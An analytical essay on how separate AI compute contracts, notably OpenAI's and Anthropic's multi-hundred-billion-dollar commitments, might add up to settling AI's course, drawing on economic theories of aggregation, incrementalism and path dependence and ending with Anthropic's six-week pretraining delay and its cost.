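# How many separate investment commitments may decide the course of AI

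## How many small decisions can add up to a large one

Artificial intelligence systems run on computing power, or compute, which requires chips, data centers and a great deal of electricity. Between 2024 and 2026, companies and governments signed trillions of dollars' worth of contracts for them. Many of the largest buyers were hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The people who approved each contract judged it on its own terms, asking, for example, whether the price was fair or the power would arrive on time. Informed people disagree about whether the contracts together have also settled the much bigger question of how far and how fast societies go with AI.

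Each such contract is a commitment, meaning a promise, contract or built asset that makes it harder to change course later. Aggregation happens when separate decisions add up to an outcome that nobody had to approve as a whole. Economists, ecologists and political scientists have argued about aggregation since around 1960, mostly in relation to railways, wetlands and public budgets. Some thought it was a serious failure of collective choice, while others thought it was the only way a complicated society can decide anything.

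### A railway and a salt marsh

In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, a short history of the episode, describes the train as slow and uncomfortable, but the only reliable way into town in all seasons and weather. People drove, flew or took a bus when they could, and took the train only when they couldn't. The fares brought in too little to keep the service going, and in May 1959 the railway shut the line, to the commuters' dismay.

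In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn (1966) built a general argument on cases of this kind. Each traveler decides about one trip, and the railway adds up those trips to decide about years of service. Suppose 100 consumers each choose option x, and the market responds with a large outcome X, equal to 100 times x. Kahn argued that it is "not necessarily true" that the same 100 people would have voted for X if asked. Each drive to Ithaca showed that the car was better that day, but it did not show how much the driver would have paid to have a train available in the next snowstorm, because the railway sold trips and had no way to charge people for keeping the service running.

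The claim is only that many small choices can add up to a result people would not have chosen. Small choices can also add up to what people want, so anyone who applies the claim to a real case has to show what people would have chosen, which is hard. In the usual retelling, most of Ithaca's inhabitants wanted to keep the train, but they never voted on whether to keep it at the cost of a subsidy. Knowing that cost, they might have let the line close.

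Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching text on Kahn, concludes that markets present people with small decisions and that only governments can put large ones to voters. But governments often fail to do so, it says, because they lack foresight or face pressure from special interests. Leaving the decision to the state therefore does not remove the problem.

William Odum, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, applied the argument about markets to land in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). His main example was the coast of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half its marshland between 1950 and 1970. No one planned this loss. Owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, without ever considering whether the two states should keep their marshes. Odum thought the public would probably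 have favored keeping them, though this too is a guess. The Florida Everglades were harmed in the same way by a wider range of separate decisions, such as adding a drainage canal, a road, a retirement village or a well for Miami's drinking water. Together, these decisions reduced the flow of surface water into the national park and made droughts worse and fires hotter.

The two stories differ in whether anyone saw the total, and that difference matters for AI. In Ithaca, the railway saw it in its accounts and made one large decision based on them. On the New England coast, nobody did, and each official saw only one tract.

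Odum thought higher authorities rarely step in because planners and politicians find it easier, and politically safer, to rule on a single piece of land than to write a policy for a whole coast. Agencies that could take the wider view, he argued, often leave the matter to lower levels by default. He proposed training more people to think about whole systems, though he did not expect this to work soon.

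### Fifty sensible approvals

Individually reasonable approvals can leave everyone worse off. Suppose 50 regions can each approve one project. Each project brings its host region a benefit of 10 and costs that region 4. It also imposes a cost of 0.2 on every one of the 50 regions, including the host, perhaps by raising the price of electricity on a shared grid. A region that approves its project gains 10 − 4 − 0.2 = 5.8 whatever the other regions do, so all of them approve. Each region then bears 50 × 0.2 = 10 in shared costs and ends up with 10 − 4 − 10 = −4, which is 4 less than if no region had built anything.

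No region made a mistake, because one that refused while the other 49 went ahead would lose 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 and gain nothing, which is worse than losing 4. But if the regions had voted between all 50 projects and none, every region would have chosen none. This is a numerical example of the difference Kahn described between making 100 choices of x and voting for X.

Even a tiny shared cost can make the approvals add up to a loss. With a local surplus of 6 (the benefit of 10 less the local cost of 4) and 50 regions, this happens whenever each project costs each region more than 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12. That is 1.2 percent of the project's benefit, which an appraisal of a single project could easily round to zero.

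However, one project in this example costs the 50 regions a combined 4 + 10 = 14 and yields only 10. An official who counted the costs in every region would have rejected the first application without knowing about the other 49. On these numbers, the mistake is counting costs in too few regions, and an official could avoid it without seeing the total for all 50 projects.

That changes if the harm starts only past a threshold. Suppose the shared grid can absorb the first 30 projects without harm, and each of the last 20 leaves every region 0.5 worse off. With all 50 built, each region again ends up 4 worse off (6 − 20 × 0.5). But the first 30 approvals were right, because 30 regions gained 6 each and nobody lost. The 31st project also has a local surplus of 6, but it causes a total loss of 25 across the regions. An official can't distinguish it from the 30th by studying the project itself,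 so in this version someone has to keep a running total. Marshes and power grids plausibly behave more like this version.

### The defense of small steps

Charles Lindblom of Yale University noticed the phenomenon before Kahn did and drew almost the opposite lesson. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) remarked of the American federal government that "a policy is not always a decision". A budget deficit, for instance, often results from separate choices about taxes and spending. Congress passed a series of appropriations bills and never enacted the budget as a whole. Economists saw these practices as defects. Lindblom replied that they had not shown any bad effects, only that Congress did not match a model of rational choice drawn from problems small enough for one person to hold in mind.

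Lindblom's main argument was that no person or committee could make all the comparisons that a real overview requires. The federal budget document of the time ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings. Dividing up the work helps only so far, because someone at the top still has to fit the parts together, subordinates have reasons to misreport, and every subcommittee grows attached to its own goals. He thought a more ambitious attempt at an overview might well make decisions worse by overloading people who were already at their limit.

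He also pointed out that people disagree about ends. One legislator may want lower taxes for their own sake and another as a means to full employment, but both can vote for the same tax cut. If they had to agree first on what the cut is for, they might never vote. A government that insisted on a clear choice of direction before every step would lose many of the agreements that hold it together.

Lindblom's earlier and more famous essay, *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), argues that policy-makers who move by small steps learn from each one and can correct a mistake before it grows. This is the part of the defense of incrementalism most relevant to investment. Leslie Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) likewise identifies remediation and reversibility as the benefits that Lindblom's work seemed to promise. In this tradition, an incremental decision is a choice to change existing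 arrangements slightly without examining their direction.

Most of Lindblom's defense seems right about annual budgets. A legislature that gives an agency 5 percent more this year can take it back next year, when it will know more. The defense is much less persuasive about a drained marsh or a power plant, where each step is small next to the whole but still hard to undo. It therefore weakens as steps become harder to reverse. His doubts about overviews still hold, and they apply fully to anyone who proposes to watch every AI contract in the world.

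### Two levels of looking

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist then at Columbia University, tried to keep what Lindblom had right while leaving room for large choices. He proposed his model, mixed scanning, in a 1967 article and returned to it in 1986. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) summarizes the model. Fundamental decisions set the direction for later choices, and incremental decisions either prepare the way for fundamental ones or work them out in detail. Scanning includes searching for information, weighing it and drawing conclusions.

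The 1967 article explained the two levels with a weather satellite. A detailed survey of the whole sky would cost too much and produce more data than analysts could handle. Watching only the places where storms formed last year would miss a storm somewhere new. Etzioni's satellite therefore carries two cameras, a wide-angle one that covers the whole sky coarsely and another that zooms in where the first picks up something odd. This arrangement can still miss trouble that only the detailed camera would show. Etzioni accepted that risk, and his model has rules for moving effort between the levels as the situation changes. This is a decent answer to Lindblom's point about human limits, since a coarse first look does not require the thousands of comparisons that Lindblom thought impossible.

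Etzioni disagreed with Lindblom about what small steps add up to. He argued in 1967 that nothing in a series of small steps guides how they accumulate. They may return to where they began or scatter in all directions, and without a prior fundamental decision they amount to drift. In an editorial for Science (1974), a year into the energy crisis, Etzioni agreed with the incrementalists on a good deal, including that master plans often fail and that gradual change spares people pain, but he argued that some situations leave no time for it. At the start of the Korean War, the United States found that it had to double defense spending as a share of national output within one year. On energy, by contrast, it had a slogan about self-reliance and cost estimates as high as $700 billion, but it had not really decided which energy sources to develop or whether independence was worth the price.

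Drift in Etzioni's sense differs somewhat from aggregation in Kahn's. Etzioni worried about steps that lead nowhere, whereas the marsh conversions had a definite direction because the same incentive acted on every landowner. AI investment looks more like the marshes, since the buyers face similar pressures and move in a similar direction. Etzioni's emergencies were also easy to see, as the energy crisis was to everyone in 1974. When a total builds up from routine approvals, there may never be a day when anyone feels the need to decide. The broad review that Etzioni compared to a wide-angle camera then has to prompt the decision that a crisis would otherwise prompt.

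*Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) raises a different difficulty, arguing that many decisions in organizations have no identifiable moment. It quotes an executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." It also repeats a story about another carmaker whose top managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to launch a major new model. Possibly no one had, and the car came about through thousands of small actions that began when someone made a clay model and an engineer worked out some implications.

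Even when a decision leaves a record, the record can be misleading. The minutes of a board meeting may show that the board approved a new factory, although the owner had decided to build it six months earlier, on a visit to the site. The managers may also have seen the approval as a minor choice of location or as a bet on a whole new market.

If this is right, it is normal in large organizations that "nobody ever decided", and this is poor evidence that something went wrong. It also blurs Etzioni's distinction between fundamental and incremental decisions, since building the same factory can be fundamental to one manager and incremental to another. Defining a commitment by what it costs to leave avoids part of the problem, because a contract has a date and a termination clause, while it is often impossible to say when a chief executive became convinced. But this definition introduces a bias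 that Langley and colleagues warned about, because people who study documents miss the decisions that leave none.

### Why a bad project can be worth finishing

Small decisions can also produce a large one when they are made over time, even by a single decision-maker. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 8. Nobody should start it, because it would lose 2. But if someone starts it anyway and spends 4 that can't be recovered, finishing costs only 6 more and yields 8. Stopping at that point would mean a total loss of 4, while finishing would mean a total loss of 2, so the rational choice is to finish.

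The calculation above compares only the remaining cost with the expected gain, leaving out the 4 already spent. It therefore differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, the error of treating money already spent as a reason to continue, though the two are easy to confuse. If the project's expected worth drops from 8 to 5 after the first 4 is spent, finishing costs 6 to gain 5, and the right decision is to stop. A manager who continues to avoid wasting the 4 commits the fallacy.

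With these numbers, finishing is better than stopping as soon as more than 2 has been spent. Someone who wants the project therefore has a reason to start work before anyone examines it closely, and a reviewer who arrives late will correctly advise finishing it. If fifty such projects were each reviewed this late, all fifty reviewers would give correct advice, but no one would have examined the decisions to start.

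Exit cost, what a party must pay or lose to abandon a commitment, has the same effect even before construction begins. Suppose the buyer has spent nothing but has signed a contract with a cancellation penalty of 3. Going ahead loses 2 and cancelling loses 3, so the buyer goes ahead. Resale value has the opposite effect. If the buyer has already spent 4 but another user would pay 3 for the half-built project, stopping brings in 3 and finishing brings in 2, so the buyer stops. In general, the buyer does better to finish when the project's worth minus the remaining cost exceeds the resale value minus the cancellation penalty.

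Path dependence is the same idea applied to many decisions by many parties. Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), explained it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back with another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds, and after three reds in a row it is four fifths. By the hundredth draw, one more ball hardly changes the proportions. The early draws are pure luck, yet they affect the final mix far more than the late ones.

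Pierson, following the economist Brian Arthur, gave four reasons why real choices can work this way. Starting up is expensive, so people keep using what they have already paid for. They get better at using it with practice. They benefit from using what others use. They also choose the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

Such a process may end in lock-in, where leaving the path is so difficult or expensive that the alternatives are in practice closed. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000) applied the idea to fossil fuels. Power plants, roads and cars developed together with the regulators, professions and habits that served them, and this combination held back cleaner technologies even where those had economic advantages. Institutions, as well as physical infrastructure, can therefore make a path hard to leave.

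Writers on AI have taken up these ideas, with mixed evidence. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, treat AI as a global infrastructure and list path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify its environmental harm. They rely on a literature review and six expert interviews, which they present as illustrative, so their work makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure it.

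Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of AI in which harm builds up gradually and nobody stops it. He objects that their feedback loops only reinforce the trend, although people who dislike where things are going organize, argue and vote. He lists path dependence and lock-in among the forces that will shape AI, alongside mobilization and countermobilization, and he expects trajectories that may branch or reverse. This is a fair warning against inferring lock-in from a large total, because the urn model leaves out people who could object to the outcome.

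### How firmly a commitment binds

News reports often put very different promises under one dollar figure. The following ladder runs from the loosest to the firmest.

| Commitment | What it is | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A public statement of a plan | Embarrassment, perhaps a lower share price |
| Letter of intent | A written outline of a deal the parties still hope to sign | Time and legal fees, usually no damages |
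| Conditional contract | A contract that takes full effect only if something else happens, such as a permit or a loan | Little or nothing if the condition fails, damages if it holds |
| Take-or-pay contract | A contract under which the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses what it bought | The minimum payments still to come, or a smaller sum that the seller will accept |
| Built asset | A finished data center, power plant or transmission line | The money spent, less what the asset would fetch in a sale or earn in another use |

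The order is a rule of thumb. A data center that sells easily may be cheaper to leave than a take-or-pay contract with 15 years to run. The order also depends on whether one is considering the company's course or society's, since the contract may be the heavier burden for the company but the building probably is for society. If the buyer under a long contract goes bankrupt, a court may reduce or cancel the payments. A finished data center remains after its owner fails, and a new owner who buys it at a low price has every reason to run it.

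Announcements deserve more attention than their low place on the ladder suggests. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Investment can work similarly. If a technology company announces a data center and a utility believes it and orders a power plant, an announcement at the bottom of the ladder has led to a commitment near the top, and the utility bears the exit cost.

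The parties to a contract can also shift exit costs on purpose. A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover the loss if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at a later date. A tenant with a short lease is less free to leave than it looks if it has also guaranteed the building's value, because much of the cost of leaving then comes from the guarantee.

### What a commitment can settle about AI

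What can be called an AI trajectory has three parts: how much computing capacity exists, what people use it for, and what kind of AI developers pursue. Saying that commitments have decided "the course of AI" treats these as one. Contracts for chips and power directly affect capacity but leave its use much more open. Schön and colleagues report a McKinsey scenario for 2030 in which data centers draw 171 to 219 gigawatts, up from about 60 in 2023, and AI accounts for around 70 percent of capacity. That AI share could be used for medical research or advertising without a change in any power contract.

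Investment commitments are even less closely tied to the kind of AI that gets built. Large stocks of specialized chips make computation-heavy methods cheaper to pursue, and companies with payments to meet will look for products that use those chips. This pressure might be strong, but a lab that found a better method needing less compute could still switch. Evidence that capacity is locked in therefore doesn't show that AI's purposes or methods are locked in too.

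All of this comes down to four questions that one can put to any particular commitment.

- How large is it, and how long does it last? A dollar figure means little without the number of years it covers, its place on the ladder, and some idea of the size of the market or grid around it.
- What does exit cost, and who would pay? The answer can change over time, as with the project that became worth finishing once more than 2 had gone. It can also fall on someone who never signed, such as the customers of a utility.
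- Who decided, and what question did they have in front of them? A board that approves a purchase, a regulator that rules on a power plant and a town council that rezones a field can all do their jobs properly without any of them considering how much AI infrastructure there should be.
- Did anyone see the total? Environmental law has rules that make agencies count cumulative effects, and central banks have begun to add up AI commitments for their own purposes. Seeing the total is also different from being able to act on it. The railway at Ithaca could do both, and it closed the line.

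## The computing contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent most of the computing power they use. They sign contracts with firms that buy chips and build data centers, and those firms borrow money on the strength of the contracts. A commitment from either lab can therefore help finance a data center that another company owns. The ledger in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. It excludes the hyperscalers' spending on their own chips and buildings, a separate and very large sum that central banks have begun to watch.

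Anthropic has had to publish its contract terms and OpenAI has not, so comparing the two is useful. Anthropic also announced on November 30, 2026 that it had postponed training its next model, which provides a rough test of whether a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in obligations can still slow down.

### From Stargate to $1.4 trillion

On January 21, 2025, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House beside the heads of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The companies said they intended to spend $500 billion on American data centers within four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The commitment was only an announcement, the first stage on the way to a built asset, and the companies had not yet said where most of the money would come from.

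Part of the plan became a firmer commitment within months. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed to rent data centers from Oracle under the Stargate name for about $300 billion over roughly five years, beginning in 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's revenue of about $13 billion in 2025.

More deals followed that autumn, many of them measured in gigawatts of electrical capacity. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. In September the chip designer Nvidia signed a letter of intent, an outline agreement, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In October its rival AMD agreed to supply 6 gigawatts of chips and gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares for almost nothing as the two companies reached set milestones. Broadcom, which helps other firms design chips, signed a term sheet, also an outline agreement,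 for 10 gigawatts. OpenAI then promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, and in the same agreement Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's business first. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025).

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*, OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave came to more than 20 gigawatts, and its executives put the cost of each gigawatt at about $50 billion, for a total of about $1 trillion. Such totals are rough estimates. The Broadcom agreement, for example, had no public price, and its 10 gigawatts would cost $350 billion at an industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt, or $500 billion at the executives' figure. Gil Luria,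 an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told the Financial Times that "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments."

In October and November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years for roughly 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the executives' estimate. So this total, which newspapers repeated around the turn of 2026, was largely an estimate of what planned capacity would cost, and OpenAI had never contracted to pay it.

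### How much of it OpenAI has signed

The least binding promises changed first. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Nvidia's share was a $30 billion stake, together with about 3 gigawatts of capacity for running models and 2 gigawatts for training them. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion From Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*, this replaced an earlier, non-binding letter of intent for $100 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, of which about $35 billion depends on conditions and lapses at the end of 2028. OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services, which more than tripled its signed contract with Amazon.

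| OpenAI's deal | Size when announced | Place on the ladder | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion | Announcement | Part of it became the Oracle contract |
| CoreWeave, March 2025, and the chip maker Cerebras, January 2026 | $11.9 billion and over $10 billion | Signed contracts that OpenAI can partly cancel | Grew to $42.4 billion together |
| Oracle, summer 2025 | About $300 billion | Signed contract, exit terms undisclosed | About the same in November 2026 |
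| Nvidia, September 2025 | 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent | About 5 gigawatts and a smaller investment |
| AMD, October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Closest to a conditional contract | No public price |
| Broadcom, October 2025 | 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent | No public price |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | $250 billion | Signed contract, exit terms undisclosed | Unchanged by the February financing |
| Amazon, November 2025 | $38 billion | Signed contract, exit terms undisclosed | Grew to $138 billion |

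AIStockWire's total of $730.4 billion is about half of Altman's $1.4 trillion. As the table shows, it consists of $688 billion for Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon and $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras, with nothing for Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. Most of the difference is probably capacity that OpenAI has described in gigawatts but not yet bought.

AIStockWire found no cancellation terms in any supplier's filing or company announcement for the $688 billion, which is 94 percent of the total. These contracts may be as firm as take-or-pay, or OpenAI may have negotiated generous exit terms, so claims that it is locked in or can easily walk away are guesses for this part of the total.

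In August 2026, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology outlet The Information. This latest forecast covers planned spending only through 2030, and some of the signed contracts run longer. The increase shows that OpenAI was still raising its plans a year after skeptics first doubted it could pay.

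OpenAI's directors presumably approved the largest contracts, but a private company has no duty to publish what they considered. The suppliers' boards had their own shareholders to think about. Microsoft's deal came closest to a public decision, because it was part of a restructuring of OpenAI that the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed. They wanted to know whether OpenAI's nonprofit parent would keep control and receive fair value, and had no reason to ask whether $250 billion of computing was the right amount.

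If OpenAI did walk away, much of the loss would fall on suppliers and their investors. They suffered a smaller loss on October 8, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been assuming about $70 billion. The gap was largely a matter of definition. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) recounts that CoreWeave's shares still fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's 6 percent, though none of the affected companies' filings that day mentioned OpenAI. Some suppliers are tiny relative to their contracts. The labs have promised Nscale, a British data center start-up, 3,133 times its yearly revenue.

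### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026, and American law required it to file a registration statement, Form S-1, setting out its obligations. Until then, outsiders had to total these obligations from other companies' documents, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* did. SpaceX disclosed one contract in its prospectus, and the data center company TeraWulf disclosed a twenty-year lease in Kentucky. A reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings.

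The reported totals for Anthropic's computing commitments rose quickly. In December 2025, 龙 reports, Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. By September 2026, The Information had counted $517 billion of deals over roughly a decade. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the first version of Anthropic's S-1 filing, dated October 26, as containing roughly $800 billion of commitments (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). An amendment of November 2 raised the figure to $895.4 billion, and the S-1/A amendment of November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion.

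Only some of this growth comes from better disclosure and longer time horizons. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Three months later the total for such leases was $451.2 billion, about $130 billion more. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. Other companies finance and own the buildings, and lenders trust them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

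Anthropic's computing payments are spread over nearly two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion is due between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

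### What Anthropic would have to pay to leave

The firmest contracts are with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists their terms, based on the November 2 amendment. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and June 2033. The Microsoft deal had grown from the $30 billion that Fierce Network, a trade publication, listed when the companies announced it in November 2025.

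Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a "true-up" clause that enforces a minimum purchase. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion. These take-or-pay contracts total $276.2 billion, or about 31 percent of what Anthropic has committed to spend.

AIStockWire reports that under the November 10 terms, Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. It can also drop any part, or tranche, of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft does not deliver. This second right may matter in practice, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was running late. Both rights depend on a supplier's failure, so Anthropic has no right to leave simply because it has changed its mind about how fast AI should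 develop.

The ledger classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. It classes no other buyer's contracts as non-cancelable. This difference probably reflects disclosure more than Anthropic's terms, because the other buyers' contracts may contain equally strict clauses that nobody has had to publish.

Other commitments are much less binding than their headline value suggests. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for AI servers under a contract that runs to May 2029 and could cost $45 billion in all. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion more, one twelfth of the full $45 billion. SpaceX could also give notice, so Anthropic can't be sure of keeping the capacity.

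Anthropic can terminate some of the $451.2 billion of leases that had not started, and others depend on whether the landlord obtains financing or permits. On the ladder these are conditional contracts. A town council could release Anthropic from a lease by refusing a permit, for example. Once the landlord has its loan and its permit, the same lease may bind for 15 or 20 years. Some of Anthropic's power agreements also run for 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub, about four times as long as its chip leases, and the chips will be obsolete well before those agreements end.

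The ledger's $671.5 billion and the $451.2 billion of unstarted leases should not simply be added. Their sum, $1,122.7 billion, is more than Anthropic's own total, so the two figures must overlap or be counted under different rules. AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including "up to" amounts that Anthropic may never spend. It lists data center leases in a separate table because a tenant often resells leased space as cloud computing. Anthropic's total also omits some likely spending. Sean notes that its table of obligations excludes additional Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which would cost an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion.

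Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, while the founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz is skeptical of this arrangement. He points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust resembles a good corporate governance body more than an AI safety body. Still, Anthropic's directors, unlike Oracle's, have a legal reason to consider the course of AI when they approve a computing contract, though the public can't see whether they have done so.

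### The case for buying years ahead

Both companies argue that they must commit early. A data center takes years to plan, power and build, and the labs must reserve it before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company could lose customers to competitors if it buys too little capacity, and that revenue may not cover the bills if it buys too much, according to EconoTimes. Altman made a similar argument the month before, and judged that a shortage was more likely than a surplus for OpenAI and would be more serious. OpenAI's executives also regard their contracts as an advantage over rivals who reserved less.

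Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, which means it sees about a 90 percent chance that demand will be higher. In the textbook model of a shop that must order stock before it knows demand, the shop should order up to the 10th percentile only if each unsold item costs it nine times as much as each missed sale. That would be far too cautious for ordinary goods, but it makes more sense for a company that could go bankrupt. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei* also discussed the criticism that Anthropic was buying too little computing power for someone who expects AI to become so powerful so soon.

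However, this kind of caution leaves about a one in ten chance that growth falls below the scenario. It also protects only Anthropic, because the planning rule limits the risk that the company can't pay, but not the total capacity the world ends up with when every lab plans its purchases this way. A lab that held back alone would lose customers to the others, much as a region that refused its own project would still have paid for its neighbors' projects.

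The contracts also followed existing demand. 龙 traces Anthropic's buying spree in 2026 to the explosive growth of two products, the programming tool Claude Code and the office assistant Cowork. This counts in the companies' favor, since they weren't simply betting on a distant future. Ordinary customers also contributed to the total by each buying a subscription, just as Ithaca's travelers contributed to the fate of their train.

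### Six weeks without a training run

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies across the industry must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety has time to keep up. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not do most of this alone. A month later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had taken a small step alone by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data on a large number of chips.

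*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives the reasons for the pause. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) and better security for the next generation of models than it had at the time, and it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve both. The security work included protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments continued during the pause. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

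Amodei announced a second measure as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days.

The training delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and a single large run is one of many steps toward those capabilities.

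The waiting period applies to each new generation of models, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Both figures come from one group's forecasting model, so they are only a rough guide.

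Some critics thought Anthropic's measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's program to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the new essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement.

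A delay's value as evidence about lock-in depends more on its cost than on its length. The filing allows a rough estimate of that cost. If the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September fell evenly across the year, six weeks' worth would be about $8.1 billion. The strict minimums are smaller. Sean spreads the three cloud contracts evenly over their terms and gets about $34 billion a year, or $3.9 billion for six weeks. As a check, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or $4.5 billion per six weeks. Payments grow as suppliers hand over capacity, so the amount for this winter is probably between $4 billion and $8 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford that.

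### Why the payments didn't force the training run

Anthropic owed those billions whether pretraining began in November or in January, so they were not part of the cost of the delay. Suppose the chips reserved for the run cost $1 billion to rent for six weeks, and Anthropic can earn $800 million by using them to serve customers in the meantime. Because Anthropic owes the $1 billion either way, the delay costs it whatever it loses by having the new model six weeks later, minus the $800 million.

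The chips could probably have been used for other work. In the third quarter, demand exceeded Anthropic's long-term supply, and the company spent about $5 billion on short-term computing and went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company that short of computing can use spare capacity to answer customers' requests or to rent less elsewhere. The substitution isn't perfect. Nvidia's deal with OpenAI separates capacity for training from capacity for running models, which suggests that buyers don't treat all capacity as interchangeable. But the contracts in Anthropic's filing require it to pay for computing and let it choose how to use it.

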